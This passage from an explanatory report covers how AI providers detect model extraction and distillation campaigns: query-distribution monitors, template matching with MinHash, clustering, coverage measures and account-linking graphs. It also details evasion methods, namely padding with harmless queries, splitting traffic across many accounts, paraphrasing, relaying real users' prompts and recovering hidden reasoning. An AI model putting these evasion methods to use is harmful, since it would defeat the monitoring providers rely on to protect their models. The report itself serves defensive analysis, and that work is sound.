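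Pal and colleagues assume that an attacker's images differ in kind from the training data, and they tested attackers who sent random noise, altered real images, or unrelated photographs like those found on the web. The honest customers sent either images like the training data or images of related classes that the model had never seen, such as unfamiliar road signs. With a threshold of 0.5, VarDetect caught all the attackers and passed all the honest customers on all three image collections. At 0.25, it flagged the honest customers with unfamiliar classes on two collections, and at 1.0, it missed the attackers who sent unrelated photographs on two. The range of good thresholds is therefore fairly narrow. The results also don't show how often an individual honest customer would be flagged, because Pal and colleagues report a single yes or no for each type of customer.

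The VarDetect study also measured how accurate the attacker's copy was, which most studies of detection leave out. With 100,000 queries and unrelated photographs, an attacker could build a copy of the road-sign classifier that was 94% accurate. When VarDetect blocked the attacker at the first alarm, the copy's accuracy fell to 7%. But a monitor can catch every attacker and still let some keep most of their copy's accuracy. An attacker who altered real road-sign images still got 54%, down from 90%, and on a collection of clothing pictures the drop was only from 85% to 76%. This attacker presumably learned a lot from the queries before the alarm, because they included real images of the right kind.

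*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) replaced the map with a measure of how hard each image is for the model. During training, the provider saves copies of the classifier at intervals. Every copy then labels each incoming image, and the image's hardness is the number of copies before the label settles on its final value. If five copies label an image "cat, dog, dog, dog, dog", its hardness is 1 on a scale from 0 to 4. If they all label it "dog", its hardness is 0. Images that resemble the training data tend to be easy, but few of the images in extraction attacks are easy.

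For each customer, HODA keeps only a histogram of how many images fell on each level of hardness. It computes 1 minus the correlation between this histogram and the one for honest images, and flags the customer if the result exceeds the largest value found in 40,000 random sequences of honest images. With 11 saved copies and 100 queries per customer, HODA caught every simulated attacker in four attacks and flagged about 0.02% of 10,000 simulated honest customers. These honest customers sent different images from those Sadeghzadeh and colleagues had used to set the threshold, but both sets were random selections from the same test collection. Real customers with poor cameras or unusual subjects would probably deviate more.

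SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in the same year, is closer to PRADA. It uses an encoder that places an image and its altered copies close together, counts the pairs of near-copies an account has sent, and treats the account as suspect if there are too many. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes its underlying idea as a difference in similarity structure between extraction queries and benign ones. SEAT therefore depends on the attacker sending many variants of the same inputs.

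Later work on image models mostly tried to detect extraction from fewer queries. *FDINet* (2023) measures how far the features of a customer's queries deviate from those of the training set and reports that 50 queries are enough to raise an alarm. *SAME* (2023) masks parts of a queried image, fills them in with a network trained on the provider's data, and uses the result to score how anomalous the query is. Both still rely on attackers' inputs looking unlike the model's training data.

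### Attackers with ordinary photographs

An attacker can use ordinary photographs instead of manufacturing images. Knockoff Nets takes them from large public collections, and it evades PRADA's test because nobody has chosen the distances between them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues compared the monitors on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The two attacks that used ordinary photographs drew on other public collections, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet.

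| Monitor | Queries per customer | Honest customers flagged | Altered images (two attacks) | CIFAR-100 photographs | TinyImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0.01% | 0% and 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 96.7% and 94.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% and 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% and 100% | 73.8% | 100% |
| HODA (11 copies) | 100 | 0.02% | 100% and 100% | 100% | 100% |

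The attacks that PRADA misses also produce more accurate copies. With 50,000 queries and the classifier's full output, an attacker got a copy that was about 80% accurate using ordinary photographs, but only 41% to 43% accurate using altered images.

PRADA did worse than guessing on a second classifier, which had 100 classes. After 1,000 queries per customer, it caught none of the attackers who used ordinary photographs, and a lower threshold would not have helped. Guessing would rate the attacker more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest customer 50% of the time, but PRADA did so only 13% of the time for one photograph collection and 28% for the other, because the attackers' distances were closer to a bell curve than the honest customers' were.

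These numbers come from the designers of a rival monitor, who also chose VarDetect's thresholds, but the finding about PRADA has independent support. *D-ADD* (2025), which presents a different defence, also tested PRADA with ordinary photographs and describes it as unsuitable against Knockoff Nets and two attacks that need no real data. SEAT should have the same weakness, since Sadeghzadeh and colleagues consider it ineffective when the attacker's images are natural and unlike each other.

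HODA passed the test because photographs from another collection are still unfamiliar to a CIFAR-10 classifier. The HODA paper limits its claim to attackers who have little or no data of the kind the model was trained on. An attacker with such data would send mostly easy images, as honest customers do, so the histogram would not reveal the attack.

### Attackers who know about the monitor

A detector can also fail because the attacker knows how it works. All three groups in the table that had a monitor studied attackers who mix harmless queries with the useful ones, and found that such an attacker can evade the monitor by paying for enough harmless queries.

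Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew exactly how PRADA works would need 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one. This is a lower limit, because they calculated which distances would fool the test but did not produce images at those distances, and several simple ways of producing them failed. They also acknowledged that an attacker can defeat PRADA by splitting the queries across enough accounts.

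With a threshold of 0.25, VarDetect missed attackers on the clothing classifier when only 5% of their queries served the attack. When 15% did, it caught every attacker across all three collections except the one who sent unrelated photographs to the road-sign classifier, whom it caught at 25%. An attacker who stays at 5% has to send 20 queries for each useful one.

HODA held up somewhat better when Sadeghzadeh and colleagues filled up to 90% of an attacker's queries with normal images, drawn from a stock of 1,000. With a long enough record per customer, up to 4,000 queries, it still caught most of these attackers reliably. The exceptions were the two attacks that used ordinary photographs against the ten-class model, when normal images made up 90% of the queries. The researchers expect a longer record to help there too, but they had too few images to test this.

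In all three cases, extraction is still possible with the monitor in place, but it takes several times as many queries. How much this matters depends on what the extra queries cost. Someone who pays for each one might give up at ten times the price. A proxy reseller can hide its extraction queries for free among the unrelated requests its customers already pay for.

Similar monitors exist for adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a model mislabel them. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* presents one that was hard to evade even for attackers who adapted to it. The defence's own designers reported this result, as PRADA's did its perfect score. Their task was also easier than detecting extraction. According to Juuti and colleagues, an attacker with no substitute model needs hundreds to thousands of queries to make one adversarial image, all close to the same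 picture, whereas someone extracting a model never needs to send two similar queries.

### What survives for language models

These methods mostly don't transfer directly to a model like Claude. PRADA sorts queries by predicted class, and a language model has no fixed set of classes. One can still measure distances between prompts by turning each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. But there is no reason to expect the distances between an honest customer's prompts to follow a bell curve. A tutoring app with a fixed template sends many similar prompts, much like the car approaching a road sign sends similar images. Such apps are common, and SEAT would also count many similar pairs in their traffic.

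HODA relies on when a model's predicted label stops changing during training, and a reply of several paragraphs has no such label. HODA would also have to run every prompt through five or eleven earlier checkpoints of a very large model. More fundamentally, both VarDetect and HODA recognise attackers by how far their queries are from the training data. A language model's training data includes a large part of the public web, so almost any sensible prompt, including an attacker's, resembles something in it.

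Kesarwani and colleagues' idea might in principle transfer best. A provider could train a small student model on each account's exchanges and measure how much it improves. This would be expensive for millions of accounts, and it would flag every large business customer, because a few thousand good answers can already improve a small model. The old objection that a high score shows only heavy use is stronger for a general-purpose model.

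Comparing a window of queries with a reference is one part of the older work that does carry over, but the reference has to be earlier traffic from honest customers instead of the training data. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested this on text in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*. They paired prompts from four published extraction methods with ordinary queries, fourteen pairs in all, embedded all the queries, and used MMD to compare windows of 1,500 queries with honest ones. They also adapted PRADA, SEAT and four other methods to the same embeddings and set all thresholds using only honest queries. The table shows the share of windows that three of the methods flagged, by how many of the queries in a window came from an attack.

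| Method | No attack queries | 5% | 10% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 97.9% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

PRADA did much better here than against ordinary photographs, but it still missed more than a fifth of the windows that contained only attack queries. SEAT caught all of those windows but also flagged more than one in eight honest ones. The MMD row looks excellent. Liu and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of comparisons between two honest batches would exceed it, but far fewer than 5% of honest windows did. This is probably because they averaged each window's score over 20 honest batches, which evens out chance differences, but based the threshold on single comparisons.

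However, the honest traffic in this experiment was very uniform. In some pairs, the honest customers all sent film reviews or news items, and the attacker sent text derived from Wikipedia. Any method that can tell two kinds of text apart will do well on such a pair. Detection was hardest when the attacker's Wikipedia text was close in meaning to the honest queries and the window contained few attack queries. Real customers of a language model send code, legal questions and homework in the same hour, and the mix changes from month to month.

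*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports a second test, which used conversations of this kind. Khilar took about a million messages from WildChat, a public log of people's chats with AI models, and treated each network address as an account. Khilar then added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to the weekly traffic and tried a range of detectors, including the MMD test. The target was a false alarm in at most 1% of the weeks without a campaign, but the MMD test raised false alarms in 11.6% of those weeks.

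One problem is that honest traffic drifts. When Khilar set thresholds once, on early weeks, they triggered alarms in 12% of later weeks that contained no campaign. PRADA, VarDetect and HODA all use fixed thresholds, and their original evaluations used honest customers whose habits never changed. Updating the reference traffic with recent weeks helps, but a provider can't be sure that recent traffic is honest. When Khilar simulated a campaign that grew slowly during the reference weeks, every detector's detection rate fell sharply.

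Detection depended heavily on what the campaign asked about. The MMD test, the best method from the earlier test, caught campaigns that used generated maths problems in 60% of weeks and those that used generated programming tasks in 32%. With prompts from Alpaca, a broad set of everyday instructions, it caught only 1%. Those prompts come from a well-known case of real distillation, and *DistillGuard* lists Alpaca among the early projects that trained a small open model on the outputs of a commercial one.

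All these figures are for the pooled traffic of many accounts. When Khilar applied the test to each account separately, it caught at most 1% of campaigns of any kind and raised false alarms in 5.3% of weeks. The simulated accounts had too little history to look unusual. Fifty of them shared about 1,640 queries a week, or about 33 each. PRADA and HODA need about 100 queries before they can assess a customer, and VarDetect must first fill a buffer of 100. Liu and colleagues use a window of 1,500, which most accounts would not fill in a campaign like the ones Anthropic disclosed in February 2026, where accounts averaged 670 exchanges.

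Some campaigns do leave long histories. Zhipu's 273 accounts averaged about 11,000 exchanges each over ten days, many times more than any of these monitors needs. Neither of the two tests on language-model queries included accounts that large, whether honest or not, and neither used traffic from a commercial API. Only the providers could measure how often a monitor would confuse an account like Zhipu's with a busy software company's, and they have published no such figure.

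## Which prompts and task patterns suggest that answers are being collected for training?

A provider can also look for signs of distillation in the prompts, because someone building a training set needs many examples in a uniform format, on tasks the student model can't yet do well. Anthropic names three hallmarks of a distillation campaign: massive volume concentrated in a few areas, highly repetitive structures, and content that is most valuable for training a model.

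The data-analyst prompt that Anthropic published could come from an honest company or from someone collecting training data. It asks for insights, "not summaries or visualizations", and for complete reasoning. Both requests would suit a collector, because a student model that learns from text can't use charts and learns more from reasoning than from conclusions alone. But Anthropic's wording is approximate, so these details are weak evidence.

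### Why collectors write such prompts

Collectors repeat a prompt template because one script inserts each task into the same frame and another has to process the replies. Anthropic reports that the fixed prompt in Alibaba's campaign told Claude to put its reasoning between text tags, which mark where a passage starts and ends. A program can then extract the reasoning from millions of replies, which nobody could do by hand. Many legitimate applications also require a rigid format, but mostly for the answer. A program that fills in a customer's invoice, for example, has little use for the reasoning.

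Requests for written-out reasoning are valuable to a collector because training on the reasoning improves the student model. OpenAI tested this for cybersecurity skills by training copies of the same student model on either the teacher's exact reasoning traces or what customers normally see (final answers, reasoning summaries and tool calls). According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, the students trained on exact traces generally did better and stayed ahead after further reinforcement learning.

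Collectors ask for a model's reasoning in several ways. In one campaign, Anthropic saw prompts that told Claude to "translate" its previous reasoning into various languages. Prompts that ask for earlier reasoning may succeed more often. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54% of attempts, compared with 22.9% for reasoning from the current request, according to Asianet Newsable.

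Attempts to recover earlier reasoning can leave a sign that doesn't depend on how the prompt is worded. If a provider returns an encoded block in place of a hidden reasoning trace, it can in principle detect by exact comparison when that block is sent back in a different conversation or after different text. Anthropic calls editing the preceding context a common technique for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Legitimate programs also edit context, for example to shorten a long conversation, so a changed context is weaker evidence than a block that appears in someone else's conversation.

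Grading requests, which provide the reward for reinforcement learning, repeat the same rubric with many different answers. Zhipu also had Claude score and filter training data to select which examples to train the student model on. A company testing its own customer-service chatbot sends similar requests, but the answers it submits will mostly concern its own products, while a collector's can cover every subject the student model is meant to learn.

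Rankings serve a similar purpose. OpenAI lists judgements about which answers are better, and why, among the things a student can learn from. A developer can use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. Training adjusts the scores so that they predict the teacher's choices, usually with this formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the formula predicts that the teacher will prefer $A$ about 73% of the time. One ranking of five answers contains ten pairwise comparisons, although the reply may be only a few characters long. A prompt that contains one question and several competing answers may therefore match this signature. The published campaign reports mention scoring and judging, but none describes rankings specifically.

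Collectors vary the language or topic systematically because a student model learns little from repeated copies of the same example. Its training data must show the same skill applied to many subjects, and in every language in which the model is supposed to work. If a script sends each of 400 tasks in five languages, the provider receives exactly 400 prompts in each language. Real customers' traffic is rarely so even. A European retailer might send most of its questions in German, some in French and a few in Dutch.

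A collector also gains most where the teacher model is furthest ahead of the student. Analysts at CNAS note that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to prompt and in what volume. All three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 concentrated on agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, which it considers Claude's most distinctive abilities. A focus on these abilities is probably the weakest signal of all, because honest customers pay for them too. Suppose 90% of campaign accounts and 45% of honest accounts use the newest model mainly for coding. Such use only doubles the odds that an account belongs to a campaign, for example from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000.

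Finally, some requests process training data that the collector already has. Zhipu's accounts sent Claude captured reasoning to tidy up, and Xiaomi had it turn long conversations into cleaner ones. Such prompts contain output from Claude or another model as raw material. They fit OpenAI's description of Chinese companies using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", which comes from its February 2026 memo to a US House committee and is quoted in Mahmood's written testimony to that committee. An operator who has Claude write tasks, solve them, grade the solutions and clean up the results will send four kinds of prompt, probably each with its own template. Finding all four in related accounts would be much stronger evidence than finding any one of them.

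Even a perfect match does not establish that the distillation is unauthorised. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, notes in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers may authorise distillation in select cases, for instance to adapt a model to a specialised field such as the life sciences.

### From a few hundred prompts to one template

Two prompts from the same template share long runs of words. To measure this, a monitor can cut each prompt into overlapping pieces of three words, known as shingles, and compare the two sets of shingles, $A$ and $B$. Their Jaccard similarity is the number of shingles in both sets divided by the number in either:

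$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Identical prompts have a similarity of 1, and prompts with no shingles in common have a similarity of 0. A million prompts form about half a trillion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids the need to compare every pair. Andrei Broder developed it in the 1990s to find near-identical web pages for the search engine AltaVista.

A hash function assigns each shingle a number that looks random but is always the same for that shingle. For each prompt, the monitor keeps only the smallest number. Each shingle in the two prompts combined is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the two prompts' minimums match if and only if the shingle with the smallest number appears in both. The chance of a match is therefore $J$. With 128 different hash functions, each prompt has a signature of 128 numbers, and the share of positions where two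 signatures match estimates the prompts' similarity.

To avoid comparing every pair, the monitor cuts each signature into 32 bands of four numbers and looks only at pairs that agree on at least one whole band. The chance that a pair with similarity $J$ does so is:

$$1 - (1 - J^4)^{32}$$

Here is an invented example. A group of accounts sends 400 prompts in an afternoon, and 360 of them begin with these 30 words:

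> You are a careful data analyst. Support every finding with figures from the table, not with general knowledge. Show each step of your reasoning before you state a conclusion. Task:

After that comes a task of twelve words, different every time. Four of the 360 are:

- Explain why hospital readmissions rose in three regions after the 2019 reform.
- Find which store formats lost margin when the supplier raised its prices.
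- Test whether late deliveries predict cancelled contracts among the firm's small customers.
- Estimate how much of the crop loss came from drought, not pests.

A 42-word prompt has 40 three-word shingles, of which 28 fall entirely within the frame and 12 include at least one word of the task. Two prompts with the same frame but different tasks share 28 of their 52 distinct shingles, so their similarity is 0.54 and the monitor has a 94% chance of detecting the pair. If one prompt has "meticulous" instead of "careful", three of its shingles change, which lowers the similarity to 0.45 and the chance of detection to 75%. For an unrelated pair with a similarity of 0.1, the chance is only 0.3%. Missing some pairs does little harm, because each prompt has hundreds of possible partners and needs only one match to join the group.

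Once the monitor has the group, it aligns the prompts word by word. The words that match across nearly all the prompts form the frame, and the rest are the inserted tasks. This reduces the 360 prompts from 15,120 words to about 4,350, made up of one frame and a list of 360 tasks. An analyst can read the frame in ten seconds and the list in 15 minutes. The frame shows which skill the customer wants, and the list shows the range of subjects, which the analyst can compare with the customer's business. A hospital wouldn't ask about shops and crops, but a consultancy might.

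Coding tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode put their own long instructions in front of every user's request. The provider has to remove familiar text like this before it looks for near-duplicate prompts. Otherwise, the largest group of near-duplicates would come from honest users of a popular tool.

### Grouping by meaning

"Show each step of your reasoning" and "walk me through how you got there" make the same request but share almost no words, so MinHash can't connect them. Embeddings can connect them by meaning, and a clustering method then sorts the prompts into groups. K-means, a common method, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

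An embedding of the whole prompt can mislead. If a 30-word instruction precedes a 5,000-word table of hospital data, the embedding will mostly reflect the hospital data, so the monitor would group the prompt with other medical texts instead of with requests that have the same instruction. It is better to embed either the instruction alone or a language model's one-sentence description of what the customer wants.

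Clio, a system that Anthropic presented in December 2024, works in the second way. Anthropic built it to learn what people use Claude for without having employees read their conversations. A Claude model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio turns the summaries into embeddings and clusters them, and a model gives each cluster a title and a description. Clio discards clusters that represent too few users or conversations, checks the descriptions for private information, and arranges what remains in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

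In an early success, Clio exposed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for manipulating search engines, a pattern resembling an extraction campaign. The cluster broke Anthropic's rules even though no single conversation did. Anthropic also ran Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations. It limited access to the results to authorised staff and excluded trusted organisations with zero retention agreements.

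The privacy protections in Clio-style clustering limit its use for detecting these campaigns. A minimum number of users per cluster makes sense for publishing trends, but it could hide a campaign that runs heavy traffic through a few accounts. Summaries also discard exact wording, which is the best evidence of a shared template. The method is therefore more useful for noticing a strange new activity than for identifying the accounts involved.

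In 2025, Anthropic followed Clio with hierarchical summarisation, which it developed to monitor models that operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises those summaries, which can reveal a click farm, for instance, even though each click is harmless. That year, Google researchers also published Urania, which adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published results can depend on any one person's data. Anthropic's descriptions of its defences against distillation mention classifiers, behavioural fingerprinting and tools for finding coordinated accounts, but not Clio.

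#### Classifiers for single requests

Clustering finds patterns nobody has described yet, but it needs a large batch of traffic. Once analysts know a pattern, they can train a classifier on examples of it and check every new request as it arrives. Anthropic has a classifier for prompts designed to elicit a chain of thought. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI uses classifiers on inputs and outputs.

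Output classifiers have an advantage in detecting collectors of hidden reasoning, because the reasoning has to appear in the reply however the request is phrased, and the provider can compare the reply with the original trace. Asking for a translation would defeat a word-by-word comparison, but a multilingual embedding could still show that the two texts are close in meaning. Ordinary answers offer no similar signal, because collectors and honest customers want the same ones.

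A classifier's result on one request is also rarely enough to act on. Anthropic blocks requests and bans accounts when it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a campaign. The Tribune reports that OpenAI's investigation in July 2026 widened from requests that matched one extraction pattern to a larger group of users with related prompts. OpenAI has not explained how it found the related prompts, but embeddings would work well for this.

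### Narrow in skill, broad in subject

Anthropic treats concentration in a few areas as a typical sign of distillation, while Google Threat Intelligence Group used the breadth of the questions to infer what its attacker wanted. If both narrow and broad questioning are suspicious, a provider could seemingly treat any customer's traffic as evidence of distillation.

Anthropic describes concentration and Google describes breadth, but a campaign can have both properties because a collector wants to see one skill, or a few, applied to many subjects. In Google's case, the instruction about the language of the reasoning stayed constant while the questions varied. The worked example above has the same structure, with one frame and 360 unrelated tasks. Anthropic's February report also combines the two properties when it lists "reasoning capabilities across diverse tasks" among DeepSeek's targets.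 Anthropic uses concentration to tell a campaign from normal use, whereas Google used breadth to infer the purpose of an attack it had already identified.

A provider can measure both properties with entropy. It sorts a customer's prompts into clusters and calculates the share $p_k$ of the prompts in each cluster $k$:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

The quantity $2^H$ is easier to interpret than $H$ because it is an effective number of clusters, meaning the number of equally large clusters that would give the same entropy. In the following invented example, a provider has sorted its customers' prompts once by skill, such as translating or coding, and once by subject, with eight subjects in all.

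| Customer | Effective number of skills | Effective number of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance company | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| General chat app | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| Collector | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The insurer sends 95% of its prompts about insurance and uses two skills. The chat app's users ask for many different things, but some subjects are more popular than others. The collector spreads its prompts evenly over the eight subjects, and 97% of them ask for the same skill. The provider needs both columns to tell the collector from the two honest customers, and it could still mistake a translation agency for a collector, because an agency also applies one skill to every subject.

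How narrow a campaign looks depends on how the provider defines the clusters. A campaign like MiniMax's is extremely narrow if "agentic coding" is one cluster, but it could look broad if the same traffic is divided by programming language and type of bug. The provider therefore has to fix the clusters in advance and compare all customers on the same ones. Neither Anthropic nor Google has published such a measurement for the campaigns it described, so the pattern in the table is an interpretation of their descriptions.

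### Measuring coverage

Entropy depends on how evenly the prompts are spread. A simpler measure of coverage, the share of the possible inputs that a customer has reached, counts each region once, however often the customer returns to it. The provider divides the embedding space into $B$ regions, or buckets:

$$C = \frac{\text{number of buckets with at least one query}}{B}$$

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, used this quantity to defend image encoders, which return an embedding of each picture instead of a label or text. Customers use the embeddings to train a small classifier for their own task, such as recognising items of clothing. The researchers reasoned that such a customer needs only a small part of the embedding space, whereas someone copying the encoder needs examples from all of it.

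B4B assigns buckets by locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar items in the same bucket. In the usual version with random projections, the monitor picks several random directions in the embedding space and, for each one, records a 1 if the embedding points that way and a 0 if it points the other way. Twelve directions give a twelve-digit code, and so $2^{12}$, or 4,096, buckets. Two similar pictures mostly fall on the same side of each direction, so they tend to get the same code. The monitor stores only the codes each customer has used.

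With far too many buckets, nearly every query lands in a new one, so coverage only measures the number of queries. Even a simple task fills all the buckets if there are too few. Dubiński and colleagues chose 4,096 experimentally.

They then simulated honest customers using collections of clothing pictures, house numbers and small photographs of ten kinds of object. After 50,000 queries, these customers had filled less than 30% of the buckets and were filling new ones more slowly. An attacker who sent pictures from ImageNet, a very varied collection, filled 80% after about 100,000 queries. If queries fell into buckets at random, 50,000 would have filled nearly all of them, so the honest customers' queries were concentrated in relatively few buckets.

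B4B raises no alarm. It adds random noise to the embeddings, in an amount $\sigma$ that grows with the customer's coverage:

$$\sigma = \lambda\left(e^{\,\ln(\alpha/\lambda)\, C/\beta} - 1\right)$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.000001, $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.8. At 30% coverage, the noise level is about 0.0002, too small to notice. At 70% it is 0.18, and at 80% it is 1, twice the level at which honest customers' classifiers would do no better than guessing. The formula therefore acts as a soft threshold somewhere above 70% coverage.

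The table shows the accuracy of honest customers' classifiers and attackers' copies of the encoder on the ten kinds of object. LAION is a large collection of pictures from the web.

| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | Whole collection | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker, ImageNet | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Attacker, ImageNet | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker, LAION | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |

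With B4B in place, the ImageNet attacker's copy got worse with more queries, because the extra coverage brought more noise. The LAION attacker lost much less. Since the noise depends only on coverage, LAION pictures may have filled fewer buckets than ImageNet pictures, although both sets are varied and came from the web.

The honest customers in this test were easy cases because each had a single task and a tidy collection of pictures. The study did not include a customer such as a photo archive making its whole stock searchable, which would need embeddings from all over the space. It therefore shows that coverage separates one narrow task from broad copying, but not how often honest customers with broad needs would suffer.

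An attacker can also split queries between accounts to keep each account's coverage low. B4B responds by altering each account's embeddings differently, for instance by shuffling the order of the numbers, so that embeddings from different accounts are incompatible. Two accounts with 50,000 ImageNet queries each still produced a copy with 39.6% accuracy, compared with 12.0% for one account that sent all 100,000. With six accounts and about the same total, accuracy fell to 26.6%. This defense has no equivalent for text, because shuffling the words of an answer would make it useless to honest customers.

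For a language model, the provider could hash prompt embeddings in the same way, but it would first have to remove any shared template, because a long one makes all the embeddings similar and a collector's coverage look small. It would also have to compare accounts at equal numbers of queries. An account with 670 exchanges, the average in Anthropic's February campaigns, can fill at most 16% of 4,096 buckets, however varied its prompts. Coverage becomes informative for accounts with long histories or for groups of accounts that the provider has already linked.

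### Paraphrased prompts and real ones

All these signals work only if the collector's needs remain visible in the text. They weaken in different ways when the collector paraphrases the prompts or takes them from real users.

| Signal | If the operator paraphrases the prompts | If the prompts come from real users |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated template | Word matches disappear, similar meaning remains | Disappears, unless the operator's software adds its own frame |
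| Written-out reasoning | Input classifiers miss new wordings, but the reasoning still appears in the reply | Remains, because few users ask for it in this form |
| Grading and ranking | The rubric's wording varies, the structure of the request remains | Remains, though the answers under review look natural |
| Even variation of language or topic | Hardly changes | Gives way to the uneven mix of ordinary demand |
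| Focus on the model's strongest abilities | Hardly changes | Looks like any popular coding tool |
| High coverage for a narrow skill | Hardly changes | Looks like a general chat app |

Paraphrasing mainly weakens detection methods that need little compute, such as MinHash. A provider that relied on MinHash would have to switch to embeddings, which need more compute. Embeddings also produce more accidental matches, because many honest customers ask for similar things.

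Real prompts make collection harder to detect, though how much harder depends on what the operator adds. Xiaomi replayed coding sessions from real developers but added its own instructions to rebuild an environment or judge an answer, and a classifier could look for those. Live requests like those that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed need no such additions. An operator who recovers the hidden reasoning in a separate conversation still leaves distinctive traces, but one who only relays requests and keeps the final answers leaves none of the signs in the table.

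## How are thousands of accounts linked to one operator?

An operator with enough accounts can make each one look like a light user. The table shows the volumes that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed, divided by the number of accounts behind them.

| Campaign | Accounts | Period | Exchanges per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | About 24,000 | Not stated | 670 | Unknown |
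| Zhipu | 273 | 10 days | 11,000 | 1,100 |
| Alibaba | Over 3,500 | Busiest day | 850 | 850 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | 20 days | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | 10 days | 56 | 6 |
| July campaign against OpenAI | Over 4,000 users | 2 days | 4 | 2 |

No workable per-account limit would have stopped the last two campaigns, because someone asking a chatbot for help with dinner can easily send more than six requests. Zhipu's and Alibaba's accounts were far busier, but a developer running a coding agent can also produce hundreds of exchanges in a day. A limit of 100 a day would disrupt that developer's work, and Alibaba could have stayed within it by using 30,000 accounts on its busiest day.

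The averages hide a lot of variation, and OpenAI counted only requests that matched one extraction pattern. Even so, a provider that judges accounts one at a time will miss a campaign like Moonshot's relay. The provider has to work out which accounts belong together and then examine their combined traffic. Treated as one customer, the relay's 5,380 accounts made almost 300,000 requests, which is plenty for the coverage and window tests that need longer histories than most single accounts have.

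### Why an identity needs a cost

Security researchers call accounts Sybil accounts when one operator runs many of them and presents them as unrelated users. The term comes from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central server. Many of these networks protect themselves against a faulty computer by giving the same job to several computers. Douceur pointed out that this protection fails if one computer can pose as many. He showed that, without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

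One of those assumptions is that all participants have similar resources. A network could require work or money for each identity, but a participant with a thousand times the usual resources could still obtain a thousand identities.

An API provider controls who gets an account, so it could in principle allow only one per verified person or company. If it asks only for an e-mail address and a payment card, an operator can obtain both in bulk, and the protection depends on the price of an account. Suppose an account costs the operator $2. It adds about 0.02 cents to the cost of each exchange if the provider closes it after 11,000 exchanges, 3.6 cents after 56, and 50 cents after four. Spreading a campaign thinly across accounts is therefore expensive if the operator uses them for nothing else, but much cheaper if revenue from other people's traffic helps to cover their cost.

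### Accounts as a graph

A provider can represent its customers as a graph in which each account is a point (node) and a line (edge) joins two accounts that have something in common. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts the signals into four kinds: what the customer asks, who the customer claims to be, where the requests come from and how the customer behaves over time. All four can supply edges, but accounts can also share any of these traits for innocent reasons.

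| Shared trait | Innocent reason for sharing it |
|---|---|
| Payment card | Colleagues use one company card |
| Network address | A university or mobile network puts many people behind one address |
| Sign-up details | A class registers during the same lesson |
| Client software | Both customers use a popular tool |
| Prompt template | Both copied it from a tutorial |
| Timing | Both keep office hours in the same time zone |

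The provider therefore gives each edge a weight, and rare traits should count for more than common ones. Suppose that $N$ accounts exist and $n$ of them have a certain trait, such as a particular card. If one account has the trait, the chance that an unrelated account also has it is about $n/N$. If one operator's accounts always shared the trait, finding it in both accounts would multiply the odds of a common operator by $N/n$. A simple weight is the logarithm of this factor, because the provider can then add up the weights of several traits:

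$$w = \log_{10}\frac{N}{n}$$

This exaggerates the evidence somewhat, since operators vary their traits on purpose.

A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of accounts. If a campaign uses 5,000 accounts, about 12.5 million of those pairs belong to it, or one in 40,000. Two accounts so rarely share an operator that they need a combined weight of 4.6 before a common operator is as likely as not. Sharing a university network with 20,000 accounts has a weight of only 1.7, which improves the odds from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 800. Without weights, that network alone would create 200 million edges and put all 20,000 accounts in one suspicious group.

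#### Six accounts

In this invented example, the provider has a million accounts. The numbers in brackets show how many of them have the trait.

| Account | Payment card | E-mail domain | Prompt template | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Card 1 (3) | Gmail (400,000) | None | Home line |
| B | Card 1 (3) | Disposable service (200) | Analyst (40) | Home line |
| C | Card 2 (1) | Disposable service (200) | Analyst (40) | University (20,000) |
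| D | Card 3 (1) | University (15,000) | Coursework (300) | University (20,000) |
| E | Card 4 (1) | University (15,000) | Coursework (300) | University (20,000) |
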